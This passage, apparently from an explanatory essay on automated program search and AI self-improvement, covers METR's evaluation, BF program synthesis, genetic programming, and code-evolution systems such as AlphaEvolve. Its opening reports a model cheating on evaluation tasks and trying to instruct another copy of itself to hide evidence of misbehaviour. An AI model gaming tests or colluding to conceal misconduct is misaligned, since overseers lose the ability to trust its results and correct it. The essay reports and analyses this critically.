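| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the general trend, it believed the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, entirely because METR counted the same runs in different ways. A system that selected its own successors by score would face the same ambiguity, and would count cheating as success unless something detected it.

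The evaluation does not show that rewards for passing tests caused this behavior. METR notes that prompts and exact task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behavior. METR would be more worried if future models showed much less cheating, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior.

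## A recurrent network joined to evolutionary search

In 2015 skeptical_lurker suggested studying genetic algorithms and combining them with recurrent networks. Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues at Google Brain came close to doing this in *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training* (2018). They started with a small LSTM that had never seen any human code. They had it write programs, ran each one, kept the ten best, and trained the network to make those ten more likely.

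### Programs in eight commands

The programs are written in BF, a language with only eight commands. A BF program works on a row of memory cells, each holding a small whole number, and a pointer marks the current cell.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` | Move the pointer one cell to the right |
| `<` | Move the pointer one cell to the left |
| `+` | Add 1 to the current cell |
| `-` | Subtract 1 from the current cell |
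| `,` | Read the next input value into the current cell |
| `.` | Output the value of the current cell |
| `[` | Jump past the matching `]` if the current cell is 0 |
| `]` | Jump back to the matching `[` if the current cell is not 0 |

BF is Turing-complete, so with unlimited time and memory it could compute anything that C can. One of the programs that Abolafia and colleagues published reverses a list in 11 characters:

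`,[>,]+[,<.]`

With the input 2, 9, 12, it runs as follows.

| Part of the program | What happens | Output so far |
|---|---|---|
| `,` | 2 goes into cell 1 | |
| `[>,]` | 9 goes into cell 2, 12 into cell 3 and 0 into cell 4, which ends the loop | |
| `+` | Cell 4 becomes 1, so the next loop can start | |
| `[,<.]`, first pass | Cell 4 becomes 0, and the pointer moves to cell 3 | 12 |
| Second pass | Cell 3 becomes 0, and the pointer moves to cell 2 | 12, 9 |
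| Third pass | Cell 2 becomes 0, and the pointer moves to cell 1 | 12, 9, 2 |
| Fourth pass | Cell 1 becomes 0, the pointer stays there, and the loop ends | 12, 9, 2, 0 |

In the researchers' interpreter, a comma stores 0 once the input has run out, and moving left from the first cell does nothing. The program depends on both rules and uses the first to clear cells. The 0 at the end of the output apparently marks the end of the list, as it does in the task of printing "HELLO".

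The published program for adding two numbers is stranger. Given 5 and 3, it repeatedly adds one to the 3 and subtracts one from the 5. Cells in this task wrap around to 0 after 255, so the second number reaches 0 after 253 rounds. By then the first number is 5 − 253 = −248, which wraps around to 8, the correct sum.

### Scoring a wrong program

A reward of 1 for correct programs and 0 for all others would have been too sparse. In 25 runs on the reversal task, random search tried about 480 million programs and found two that worked. Each run was limited to 20 million programs, so with this reward most runs would have ended before the network found a correct program to learn from.

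Abolafia and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. If $Q$ is the program's output, $Q^*$ the correct output and $\varnothing$ an empty output, the score on one test is

$$S(Q,Q^*) = d(\varnothing,Q^*) - d(Q,Q^*)$$

The distance $d$ is the sum of the differences between the two lists at each position, plus $B$ for every missing or extra value. $B$ is the number of different values a cell can hold, which is 27 in the reversal task.

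If the correct output is 12, 9, 2, 0, an empty output is 4 × 27 = 108 away from it and scores 0, while the correct output scores 108. If a program prints only 12, 7, the differences are 0 and 2, and the two missing values add 54, so the distance is 56 and the score is 108 − 56 = 52. A program's total reward is the sum of its scores on all the tests, scaled to lie roughly between −1 and 1.

Partial credit can still lead the search away from a correct program. A program that copies the input prints 2, 9, 12, 0. Its distance is 10 + 0 + 10 + 0 = 20, so it scores 88, far more than the program that had begun to reverse the list.

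Unmatched brackets are the only possible syntax error in BF, and the researchers had their interpreter ignore them. A random string of 100 characters has about 25 brackets, and the chance that they all match is about 0.6%, so a strict interpreter would have given nearly all the early programs the same small penalty. Ignoring unmatched brackets lets every string run, which gives BF the closure that genetic programming needs. Some programs run forever, so the researchers gave a negative reward to any that took more than 5,000 steps.

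### Training on the ten best programs

The LSTM has two layers of 35 units and about 17,000 weights, compared with about 10 million in the networks Karpathy trained on Linux source code. It starts with random weights and repeats four steps.

1. The network writes a batch of 64 programs, one character at a time.
2. The interpreter runs them on the tests and scores them.
3. A list called a priority queue keeps the ten best programs so far and discards duplicates.
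4. Training changes the weights to make these ten programs more likely.

The objective in the last step is the average log probability of the programs in the queue:

$$O(\theta)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log \pi_\theta(p_k), \qquad K=10$$

Here $p_k$ is the $k$-th program in the queue, and $\pi_\theta(p_k)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ writes it. The log probability of a program is the sum of the log probabilities of its characters, so this is the same kind of training that Karpathy used on the Linux source, except that the training text is ten programs the network wrote itself.

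The queue acts as the selection step of an evolutionary algorithm, and the network replaces mutation and crossover. The network learns what the best programs have in common and writes variations on them. All ten programs in the queue count equally in training, whatever their scores. In early experiments, the network memorised very short queues too easily, and long ones let in too many bad programs. An extra term in the objective rewards the network for spreading its probability over more characters, which keeps it from writing the same program repeatedly.

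### Results on 26 tasks

Abolafia and colleagues tested the method on 26 small tasks, with 25 runs per task and a limit of 20 million executed programs per run. Every program was 100 characters long, which allows 8¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible programs. The search is easier than that count would suggest, because most characters in a working program do nothing and many different strings do the same job. On one task, printing the second of several sequences, random search succeeded in all 25 runs after an average of 1.3 million programs.

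The researchers compared priority queue training with random search, policy gradient, and a genetic algorithm based on the one Becker and Gottschlich (2017) used for BF in *AI Programmer*. Policy gradient trains the same LSTM by reinforcement learning, using the reward directly. The middle columns give the average number of successful runs per task, out of 25.

| Method | Passed the training tests | Passed all tests | Programs executed per run (millions) |
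|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2.5 | 1.0 | 18.6 |
| Genetic algorithm | 8.6 | 4.3 | 14.5 |
| Policy gradient | 3.3 | 1.5 | 18.4 |
| Priority queue training | 13.0 | 5.7 | 12.7 |

Policy gradient did little better than random search, although it used the same network as priority queue training. It learns from a good program only once, so the network can forget it. The queue keeps the program available until ten better ones have been found. Combining the two methods gave about the same results as the queue alone. Abolafia and colleagues were surprised that the queue worked so well, and suggested that it may be a simple form of hill climbing that saves its progress while the network explores. They also point out that priority queue training could start from nothing only because random programs on these tasks often earn some reward.

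More than half of the successes in the first column disappear in the second. Each task normally had 16 training tests, and held-out tests brought the total to 1,000. On the task of deleting every 1 from a list, priority queue training passed the training tests in 18 runs and all the tests in none. The program that Abolafia and colleagues published for this task deletes only the first 1 and copies the rest of the list, so evidently no list in the training tests had more than one 1. For another task, repeating each value of a list a growing number of times, they note that their program works only for lists of up to six values.

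On the reversal task, the researchers found solutions only with five fixed tests, using lists of one to five values. Fixed tests made test overfitting easier. The researchers also tried using new random tests for each program, which should reduce overfitting, but found no solutions that way. One likely reason is that a program can get into the queue by drawing easy random tests.

The lead over the genetic algorithm is also smaller when all the tests are used, at 5.7 successes to 4.3. The 4.3 is slightly too high, because the table gives the genetic algorithm 12 successes at printing "HELLO" on the training tests and 16 on all tests, although this task has only one test. Priority queue training found a program that passed every test for 12 of the tasks, and the genetic algorithm did so for 11. The network was more reliable than the genetic algorithm but barely extended the range of tasks that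 the search could solve.

No method solved the following six tasks, even on the training tests: repeating a list three times, printing a list forwards, backwards and forwards again, interleaving values from the two ends of a list, extracting part of a list, dividing by two, and removing adjacent duplicates. Dividing by two is harder than it sounds because BF can only add or subtract 1, so the program needs a loop that counts in twos and handles odd numbers.

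Only the genetic algorithm solved the task of counting the 1s in a list, and it did so in four of its 25 runs. In a separate experiment, Abolafia and colleagues let the network, trained with both methods, try 500 million programs per task and gave extra reward for short ones. This produced a program for counting 1s, but as printed it returns 1 instead of 2 for the list 2, 1, 1, 2. The same experiment produced the short programs for reversing and adding.

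These results support the first three premises on a very small scale. A recurrent network wrote working programs, selection improved them, and scores from running them completely replaced human examples.

However, each task began with a new, untrained network, so learning to reverse a list could not help the system learn to add. Abolafia and colleagues mention transfer between tasks as a possible advantage of neural networks but did not test it. The system also searched for short BF programs rather than changes to its own training code, which ran on TensorFlow, a large machine learning library.

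### The genetic algorithm for BF

Kory Becker had started on the genetic algorithm well before the LessWrong exchange. A directory page for his code, Ecosyste.ms' *AI-Programmer*, links to a January 2013 article about using artificial intelligence to write "self-modifying/improving programs". The notes to the code, *AI-Programmer*, also describe it as having self-modifying code. But an ordinary C# program runs the search and stays the same throughout, so only the BF programs change.

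Becker and Gottschlich represent a program as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Each eighth of that range stands for one command, so 0.3 means `+`. Crossover and mutation work on these lists, and a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. When the task is to print a text, each character scores 256 points minus its distance from the correct character.

The system took 49 seconds to find a program that reverses a string and 45 minutes to find one that adds two numbers. Printing "hi" took 52 seconds, while "Hi!" took more than two hours, and "I love all humans" took ten hours and about six million generations. A program for the Fibonacci sequence took about six hours in the 2017 paper, and Hackaday's *Genetic Algorithm Programmer Gets Functions* (2015) reported seven hours for an earlier version. The program's output stops at 233 because the next number, 377, does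 not fit in a byte. Becker and Gottschlich give only one time for each program, which shows little about how often the search succeeds. By contrast, Abolafia and colleagues ran their version of the algorithm 25 times on the reversal task, and it succeeded 15 times.

Some of the programs needed a lot of human help. One prints "hi", "z" or "bye" depending on whether the user enters 1, 2 or 3. To get it, Becker and Gottschlich had to give extra points for using more memory cells and subtract points for using the same output command twice. They were therefore guiding the search using their knowledge of roughly what the answer should look like.

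For safety, their interpreter stops programs after a set number of instructions. It can also simulate operations such as writing to a disk or using a network, because a random program with real access might overwrite system files.

The 2017 paper calls the system the first of its kind, which overlooks Cramer's work in 1985. Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming links the paper to a later, more modest title, *BF-Programmer: A Counterintuitive Approach to Autonomously Building Simplistic Programs Using Genetic Algorithms*.

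### A network that guides the search

A recurrent network can also guide a search for programs instead of writing them itself. Simmons-Edler, Miltner and Seung (2018), in *Program Synthesis Through Reinforcement Learning Guided Tree Search*, used an LSTM as part of a network that reads an unfinished program and estimates the reward each possible next line would lead to. The search then extends whichever unfinished program looks most promising. It never tries the same extension twice, so even with a poor network it does no worse than trying everything in turn.

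The programs were short calculations in RISC-V assembly language, without loops. With a limit of 20,000 attempts per task, the full system solved 70% to 100% more programs than the network did without the search tree. With all 17 instructions available, the full system solved about 9% of three-line programs. A leading random search method solved none of these, even with a million attempts.

### A network that seeds genetic programming

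The most literal combination of a recurrent network and genetic programming is in *Symbolic Regression via Neural-Guided Genetic Programming Population Seeding* (Mundhenk, Landajuela and colleagues, 2021). The paper applies it to symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data points, such as finding x² + x + 1 from five points.

Mundhenk and colleagues use an LSTM with 32 units to generate 500 formulas, which become the starting population for genetic programming. After 25 generations of mutation, crossover and tournament selection, they add the best formula to the network's original 500 as training material. Once the network has been trained, they discard the evolved population and start again with 500 new formulas from the updated network. They tried several training methods, and priority queue training did slightly better than the others.

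They expected the two parts to make up for each other's weaknesses. A network tends to settle on a small region of the search space, but mutation and crossover can produce formulas well outside it. Genetic programming keeps no memory between restarts, but the network does.

The test set contained 37 formulas, including 22 new ones called the Livermore set. A run counted as a success only if it found a formula equivalent to the original within two million attempts. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, with 25 runs per formula.

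| Method | All 37 formulas | Livermore set |
|---|---|---|
| Network and genetic programming | 74.9 | 71.1 |
| GEGL | 64.1 | 56.4 |
| Genetic programming alone | 63.6 | 58.2 |
| Network alone | 45.2 | 30.4 |

Sungsoo Ahn and colleagues published an earlier hybrid, GEGL, in 2020 for designing molecules, and Mundhenk and colleagues adapted it to formulas. GEGL applies only one generation of mutation and crossover between training steps, whereas the new system worked best with 10 to 25.

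Genetic programming alone clearly beat the network alone here, the reverse of the result on BF. The two experiments used different tasks and different versions of both methods, so neither shows that one search method is generally better.

Mundhenk and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When genetic programming started from random formulas instead of the network's, the success rate fell from 74.9% to 63.2%. When the network trained only on its own formulas, it fell to 66.3%. The benefit therefore depends on formulas passing in both directions between the network and genetic programming. Leaving the network's own formulas out of its training made almost no difference, presumably because the evolved ones were better.

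On three formulas that each divide one polynomial by another, the hybrid succeeded in 33.3% of runs, genetic programming alone in 2.7% and the network alone in none. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of the hybrid's successes came from one formula, which Mundhenk and colleagues had also used to tune the settings of every method. The Livermore set is better evidence because they did not use it for tuning, although they designed it themselves.

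None of the four methods, including the hybrid, found the hyperbolic sine or cosine in these runs. Mundhenk and colleagues report that the hybrid finds each about once in several hundred runs. A short polynomial closely approximates either function over the range they tested, from −1 to 1, so a formula can score almost perfectly with the wrong structure. Correcting the structure would at first lower the score. This is probably another case of Minsky's flat landscape, but with a local peak.

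The overall success rate later rose to 83.9% with the addition of two techniques that control the length and variety of the network's formulas, and a higher limit on length. The rate for the three polynomial fractions rose from 33.3% to 98.7%. But some formulas became harder to find. The rate for 4 sin(x) cos(y), for example, fell from 68% to 36%.

The hybrid still learns each formula from scratch. *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022), a review of the field, describes both the hybrid and NeSymReS, which trains a transformer on many generated examples before applying it to new problems. For programs, the corresponding step is to start with a language model already trained on human code, as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve later did.

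## Language models as the source of mutations

Abolafia and colleagues started each task with a small LSTM that had not been trained on human code. A language model trained on human code has a large advantage because it has already learned what working programs look like and how programmers change them. Since 2022, researchers have used these models to write the variants in an evolutionary search, a method called code evolution. The models are transformers, so code evolution keeps the genetic programming from the 2015 proposal but not the recurrent networks.

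### How the loop works

A standard test problem is to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A 5 × 5 grid of circles with radius 0.1 gives 2.5, and fitting the 26th circle into a gap between four others raises the total to 2.541. The best known total in early 2025 was 2.634. Code evolution varies a program that outputs a packing, usually after running some optimisation of its own, rather than varying the packing directly.

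1. An archive holds the programs tried so far with their scores. At the start it may contain only one program, which could be as simple as the grid.
2. The system chooses one or more parents from the archive. It favours high scores but sometimes picks other programs, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.
3. It writes a prompt that contains the task, the chosen programs and their scores, and perhaps error messages.
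4. The language model replies with a change to one of the programs or with a complete new one.
5. The evaluator runs the new program within a time limit, checks that no circles overlap or cross the edge, and adds up the radii.
6. The system updates the archive, for instance by keeping the new program if it beats the most similar one already there, and returns to step 2.

Only steps 3 and 4 would have been new to a user of GenProg. The evaluator is also much better than most of GenProg's because it checks the whole packing (apart from rounding errors), so a program can't pass by removing an untested feature.

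### Why model-written edits break less code

Random changes to code often break its syntax or leave variables undefined, as *Satori-SWE* (2025) points out. GenProg avoided most such failures only by strictly limiting its edits. A language model chooses each token to fit the code around it and has learned from changes people made.

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, compared the two kinds of edit directly. Their model had 300 million weights and had trained on changes from GitHub. Each training example consisted of a file, the programmer's message describing a change, and the change itself, which the model learned to predict. The researchers then took a function that reports whether an odd number of its four input bits are 1, and damaged it in up to five places. With all five bugs, its two working lines are:

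```python
bit_sum = sum([c1, c2, c3, c4])
return bit_sum % 3
```

The inputs are called b1 to b4, and the 3 should be a 2. The Python function crashes until all four names are right, so a search that corrected one name at a time would get no credit for the first three corrections, which is an example of Minsky's flat landscape.

In 100,000 attempts, random mutation never fixed all five bugs in one step, although the researchers had limited it to the type of change that was needed. Its success rate fell exponentially as they added bugs, because the chances of fixing each one multiply. The language model did fix all five. Its success rate hardly changed as the number of wrong names rose to four, because once the model has written b1 and b2, the most likely continuation is b3 and b4. The rate dropped only with the fifth bug, which is of a different kind.

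The test favors the model because the function includes a comment describing what it should return, which random mutation can't use. This advantage is fair, since real code also has comments and consistent names.

In complete searches, the share of model-written programs that run depends on the task. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, sent the prompts behind 36 notable steps in earlier searches to a model ten more times each. For the median prompt, all ten programs ran and the evaluator accepted them. These prompts had already led to good programs, so the sample is favourable. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, mention runs on another task in which about 60 of 75 proposals received a score. They also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs for machine learning competitions on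 Kaggle. These programs have to handle the details of an unfamiliar data set, and the first drafts almost never ran without errors.

Language models can also do crossover. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) describes a method that puts up to three parent programs into a prompt and treats what the model writes next as their child. The children were often valid programs, which swapping random pieces of Python can't be expected to produce as often.

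### From walking robots to mathematics

Lehman and colleagues used their model to evolve Python programs that describe two-dimensional robots made of masses and springs. A simulator measured how far each robot travelled. The search stored robots in an archive, a 12 × 12 × 12 grid divided by height, width and mass, and kept only the best robot in each cell. This method, called MAP-Elites, prevents better robots of a different build from displacing a mediocre but unusual one. Each run started from one hand-written program and tested about a million edits.

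The model had not initially been trained on programs for these robots. After a first set of runs, the researchers trained it further on the edits that the archive had accepted, and a significantly higher share of its edits then produced programs that ran. Nine runs with the retrained model yielded about 280,000 programs whose robots travelled at least half as far as the best robot in the same cell. The search improved its own source of mutations once, but further rounds of training gave diminishing returns in preliminary tests. The researchers left out the runs from one starting program because its robots still overfitted, relying on chaotic movements that seemed to work only on flat ground.

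FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in December 2023, applied the loop to open problems in mathematics. In one of them, the cap set problem, every point is a list of numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points are on a line if, in every position, their numbers are all equal or all different. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, and mathematicians want to know how large one can be. With eight positions, the points that use only 0 and 1 form a cap set of 2⁸ = 256. Three numbers that are each 0 or 1 can't all be different, so three of these points on a line would have to be equal in every position, which would make them the same point. The largest cap set known for eight positions before FunSearch had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

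FunSearch evolved only a short function that gives each point a priority. An ordinary program then added the points in order of priority and skipped any that would complete a line. According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), FunSearch kept several separate populations, called islands, and periodically wiped out the weakest and refilled them from the survivors.

AlphaEvolve, which followed in May 2025, combines large language models with automated evaluators and can evolve whole codebases rather than single functions (Google DeepMind, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It raised the best known kissing number in 11 dimensions, the number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size, from 592 to 593. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Google has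 also used AlphaEvolve on its own software, including some of the code that trains its Gemini models.

Many of the mathematical gains were small. AlphaEvolve improved the circle packing from 2.634 to 2.63586 and a bound on one of Paul Erdős's problems from 0.380927 to 0.380924. Small gains can matter in mathematics, but they don't show that a search method has become much more powerful.

### Results in 2026

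Báo Gia Lai's *AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, lists improved lower bounds for five Ramsey numbers. R(3,13), for example, is the smallest number of people that guarantees either three who all know each other or 13 who are all strangers. Its exact value is unknown, but AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 60 to 61 by finding a pattern of acquaintances among 60 people with neither kind of group. It also raised the bounds for R(3,18), R(4,13), R(4,14) and R(4,15) by one each. The report stresses that all five results came from one system, whereas researchers usually design a search algorithm themselves.

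AlphaEvolve also helped lower the bound on the matrix multiplication exponent ω, which describes how the work of multiplying two large matrices grows with their size. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve modified an optimisation program that people had written. The researchers recalculated the final bound in exact fractions because the evaluator alone was not enough to ensure that the result didn't depend on rounding errors.

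In *ImprovEvolve*, by Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, the language model writes three routines instead of one complete program. One routine creates a starting solution, one improves it and one disturbs it, and a fixed procedure alternates between the last two. The method found better packings of 11, 12, 15 and 16 hexagons in a hexagon, and of three other numbers of hexagons after an expert slightly adjusted the code. It also raised the bound in the second autocorrelation inequality from 0.96102 to 0.96258 after people scaled up the evolved program. AlphaEvolve had raised the same bound from 0.88922 to 0.8962 a year earlier, so a record set by one of these systems may still leave considerable room for improvement.

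### Comparisons with plain sampling

None of these records shows that evolution was responsible, because a strong language model might have found the same programs through repeated prompting alone. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems.

The first, independent sampling, sends the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. The second, sequential sampling, has the model write 20 programs, then picks three at random from those that ran and includes them, with their scores, in the prompt for the next 20. After ten rounds it starts again from scratch. The scores show which of the three programs did best, but there is no selection by fitness because the three are picked regardless of score.

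AlphaEvolve is not public, so the researchers compared these methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that Robert Lange, Yuki Imajuku and Edoardo Cetin released in 2025. To reduce the number of programs it needs, ShinkaEvolve discards proposals that resemble earlier ones and learns which of several language models to use. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and the same minimal information about the problem. The table gives the best results. It includes AlphaEvolve only for reference, because nobody outside Google knows its budget, which was probably much higher.

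| Problem | Better is | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
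| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Largest to smallest distance, 16 points | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Smallest triangle among 11 points | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

On two of the nine problems, independent sampling, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve all reached the same value, so those problems don't show which is better. On the other seven, ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling on five and lost on two, and it beat sequential sampling on three and lost on four. The evidence that a model benefits from seeing earlier programs is therefore stronger than the evidence that selecting the fittest ones helps.

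ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because the experiments were expensive, and single runs can mislead. When the researchers started it from a different circle-packing program, one that arranges circles in rings, two out of three runs got stuck at worse packings. A score of four to three could easily reverse if somebody repeated the runs. *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, an earlier version of the study by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, reported that random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine problems, compared with four in the 2026 version. For the 2026 comparison, the researchers first adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings because it wasn't competitive with the default ones, and this may explain part of the change. They had no obvious reason to make ShinkaEvolve look bad, since Risi works at Sakana AI, the company that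 developed it, and Lange helped with the runs.

In a partial test, OpenEvolve, another open-source system, ran for 300 generations with two OpenAI models and reached only 2.541 on the circle problem, the same value as the grid with one extra circle.

### The part that people supply

The information in the prompt mattered as much as the search method. Independent sampling reached only 2.632 on circle packing, but it matched ShinkaEvolve's 2.63598 with 1,000 programs when the prompt included a function that calculates the largest possible radii for given centres.

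Changing the formulation of the problem mattered even more. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Researchers look for functions that make a certain constant as small as possible. AlphaEvolve searched among functions built from four terms and lowered the constant from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms and rescaled them to keep the calculation stable. All three methods they tested then reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget. The new formulation lowered the constant by about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had.

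In these systems, people write the evaluator, which includes the problem's formulation. Gideoni and colleagues ask how open-ended a search can be if it never changes the formulation, which they consider the most important part of the problem. They acknowledge that a program could in principle invent a better formulation and prove it correct, but say nobody has seen one do so. A system improving itself without human help would need this ability.

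*On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026) also reports that AlphaEvolve was sensitive to the scoring function. For one family of structures, an earlier method gave better bounds than AlphaEvolve, though AlphaEvolve's Python programs could run for only two minutes.

### What happens during a run

Pelleriti and colleagues collected 121 complete runs of four open-source systems, including ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve. The runs covered six mathematical problems and ten competitive programming problems in C++, used five language models, and lasted 100 iterations each. The final best program was a median of six edits away from the starting program in mathematics and four in competitive programming, so most of the 100 iterations went into branches that did not lead to the best program.

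Changes to numerical settings were the most common type of edit but not the most useful. The odds of improving the score were about 1.6 times as high for edits that replaced part of the algorithm or made it more efficient, and 3.6 times as high for edits that added or removed an external library, although only 104 edits did the latter.

The systems also kept restoring code they had deleted. In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added had been deleted earlier in the same line of descent. In one run, a setting went from 0.99992 to 0.99988, came back a few iterations later, disappeared and came back again. The share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones, but their appendix says that the 30% also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing. Some repetition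 is harmless, since short lines such as a closing brace recur in any program. The figure still suggests a good deal of wasted work, which is odd for a search that has a complete record of what it has tried.

The researchers then asked how much of the progress came from tuning numbers in the programs. They took programs from the middle of runs, had a language model pick up to eight numbers that looked worth adjusting in each, and tried 24 combinations of values. The first eight combinations were random, and a standard method called Bayesian optimisation chose the rest based on earlier results. Tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. In 15 cases, they compared the tuned program with the run's final best score, and it matched or beat that score in 13. On one geometry problem, the evolutionary run ended with a score of 0.521, while tuning reached 0.886.

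The first half of those runs was still necessary, because someone or something had to write the program before it could be tuned. But the later iterations, which called a language model for each proposal, often did a job that another method could have done with much less compute.

To check for overfitting on the competitive programming problems, Pelleriti and colleagues took the best programs each system had found using public tests and scored them on the private tests that the contest organisers use. They report that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems on which they were scored, meaning that the public score rose while the private one fell. (One table in their appendix shows three systems at or above 30%.) Many of the losses were tiny, but some were large. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 rating points while OpenEvolve gained 1,606. Smith and colleagues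 had also found overfitting in GenProg, and better mutations did not eliminate it.

### The case for evolution

Building on earlier programs clearly helps with some problems. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*, using rules of thumb for four tasks, such as choosing a bin for each item as it arrives. Their group includes developers of one of the evolutionary systems in the study. They used a minimal loop that gives the model the best program so far, prompts it for another, and keeps the new one if it scores better. With GPT-3.5 and 500 queries, this loop did better on average than independent sampling with about ten times as many. Even with 100,000 samples, independent sampling fell well short of the best known results.

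However, the averages for sampling cover only a small top fraction of its programs, and only the best program matters in a search. GPT-3.5 was also much weaker than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind the later sampling results. Search may help a stronger model less, which would reconcile the two studies. The minimal loop also has no population or crossover, so its success is evidence for selection but not for the more elaborate parts of evolutionary systems.

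Gideoni and colleagues' own results contain similar cases. Sequential sampling scored better than independent sampling on seven of the ten Kaggle competitions, even though both methods had the model repair programs that crashed. On the kissing number problem, AlphaEvolve reached 593, far more than the 438 from sampling. The researchers suggest that a model asked for a solution tends to write one directly instead of extending a known construction, so the problem suits methods that work step by step. But ShinkaEvolve, which also works step by step, reached only 402 on its $20 budget.

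Computing time is another argument for evolving programs rather than sampling them independently. When AlphaEvolve worked on the matrix multiplication exponent, each program took about five hours to test on a graphics processor. Testing 2,000 independent samples, as Gideoni and colleagues did for their problems, would have taken about 10,000 hours. AlphaEvolve also got better results when each new program could start from the best solution its parent had found. Independent samples have no parent, so the search for a solution would have to start over for each one.

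*TurboEvolve* (2026) acknowledges that results vary greatly between runs, which makes it expensive to check whether an improvement is real, and treats this as a reason to build more stable systems. Other work examines how the field compares systems. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, which found that no developers had compared their system with a random search on the same budget. It also cites an experiment, *Evolution or Illusion?*, in which the ranking of search strategies could reverse when the budget changed. A result at $20 might therefore not hold at $2,000, and AlphaEvolve probably ran at the more expensive end. The unit for measuring budgets is also disputed, and *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) argues for counting the text that the models process.

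Researchers have begun to test newer methods against simple ones. *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) tests a method with four islands on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems and reports that it beat or tied both rivals, one of which was sequential sampling, on all nine. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), by contrast, claims that a simple climb from program to program, with the language model left unchanged, does better than repeated sampling, evolution or further training.

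*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes one of the cheapest successful systems so far, a single Python script that calls a language model once per iteration to improve the current best solver. It has no islands or archive of alternatives, and it keeps little of Koza's method beyond the rule that the better program survives. For $28, it broke ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known packings.

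## What counts as a system's own program

AlphaEvolve and similar systems mostly improve programs for outside tasks, such as packing circles. The fourth premise of the 2015 argument is that a system could also improve its own program. This premise is vague because several parts of a language model could count as its program.

### The four parts of a language model

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the short program that runs them, the training code that produced them, and the scaffold around them.

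| Part | What a rewrite can change | When the effect shows | What a test costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anything the model has learned | With the next output | Little for one set of weights, which only has to predict some unseen text |
| Running program | Speed, memory use and settings such as temperature | With the next output | Seconds, if the new version should give the same numbers as the old one |
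| Training code | What the next model learns, and how quickly | After the next training run | Usually a whole training run |
| Scaffold | What the model sees, which tools it has and how often it can retry | On the next task | Many tasks, because results vary between attempts |

Karpathy's Linux network is the hard case for the premise because its code was short and nearly all its skill lay in about 10 million weights. If somebody had rewritten the code to run twice as fast, the network would have produced the same text, with the same undefined variables, in half the time. Adding attention to the design would have required training new weights. Rewriting the code alone would therefore not have made the network more skilled. At most, new code could have filtered the output, for instance by compiling every sample and discarding the failures.

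Having the network rewrite its weights directly would have been hopeless. At eight characters each, 10 million weights make a text of 80 million characters, about a sixth as long as the Linux file. Even on a generous estimate, the network's state could hold only about 20,000 characters of random text. Nothing in the Linux source code indicates what any particular weight does. Backpropagation finds useful changes to the weights, but it is part of the training program rather than the network.

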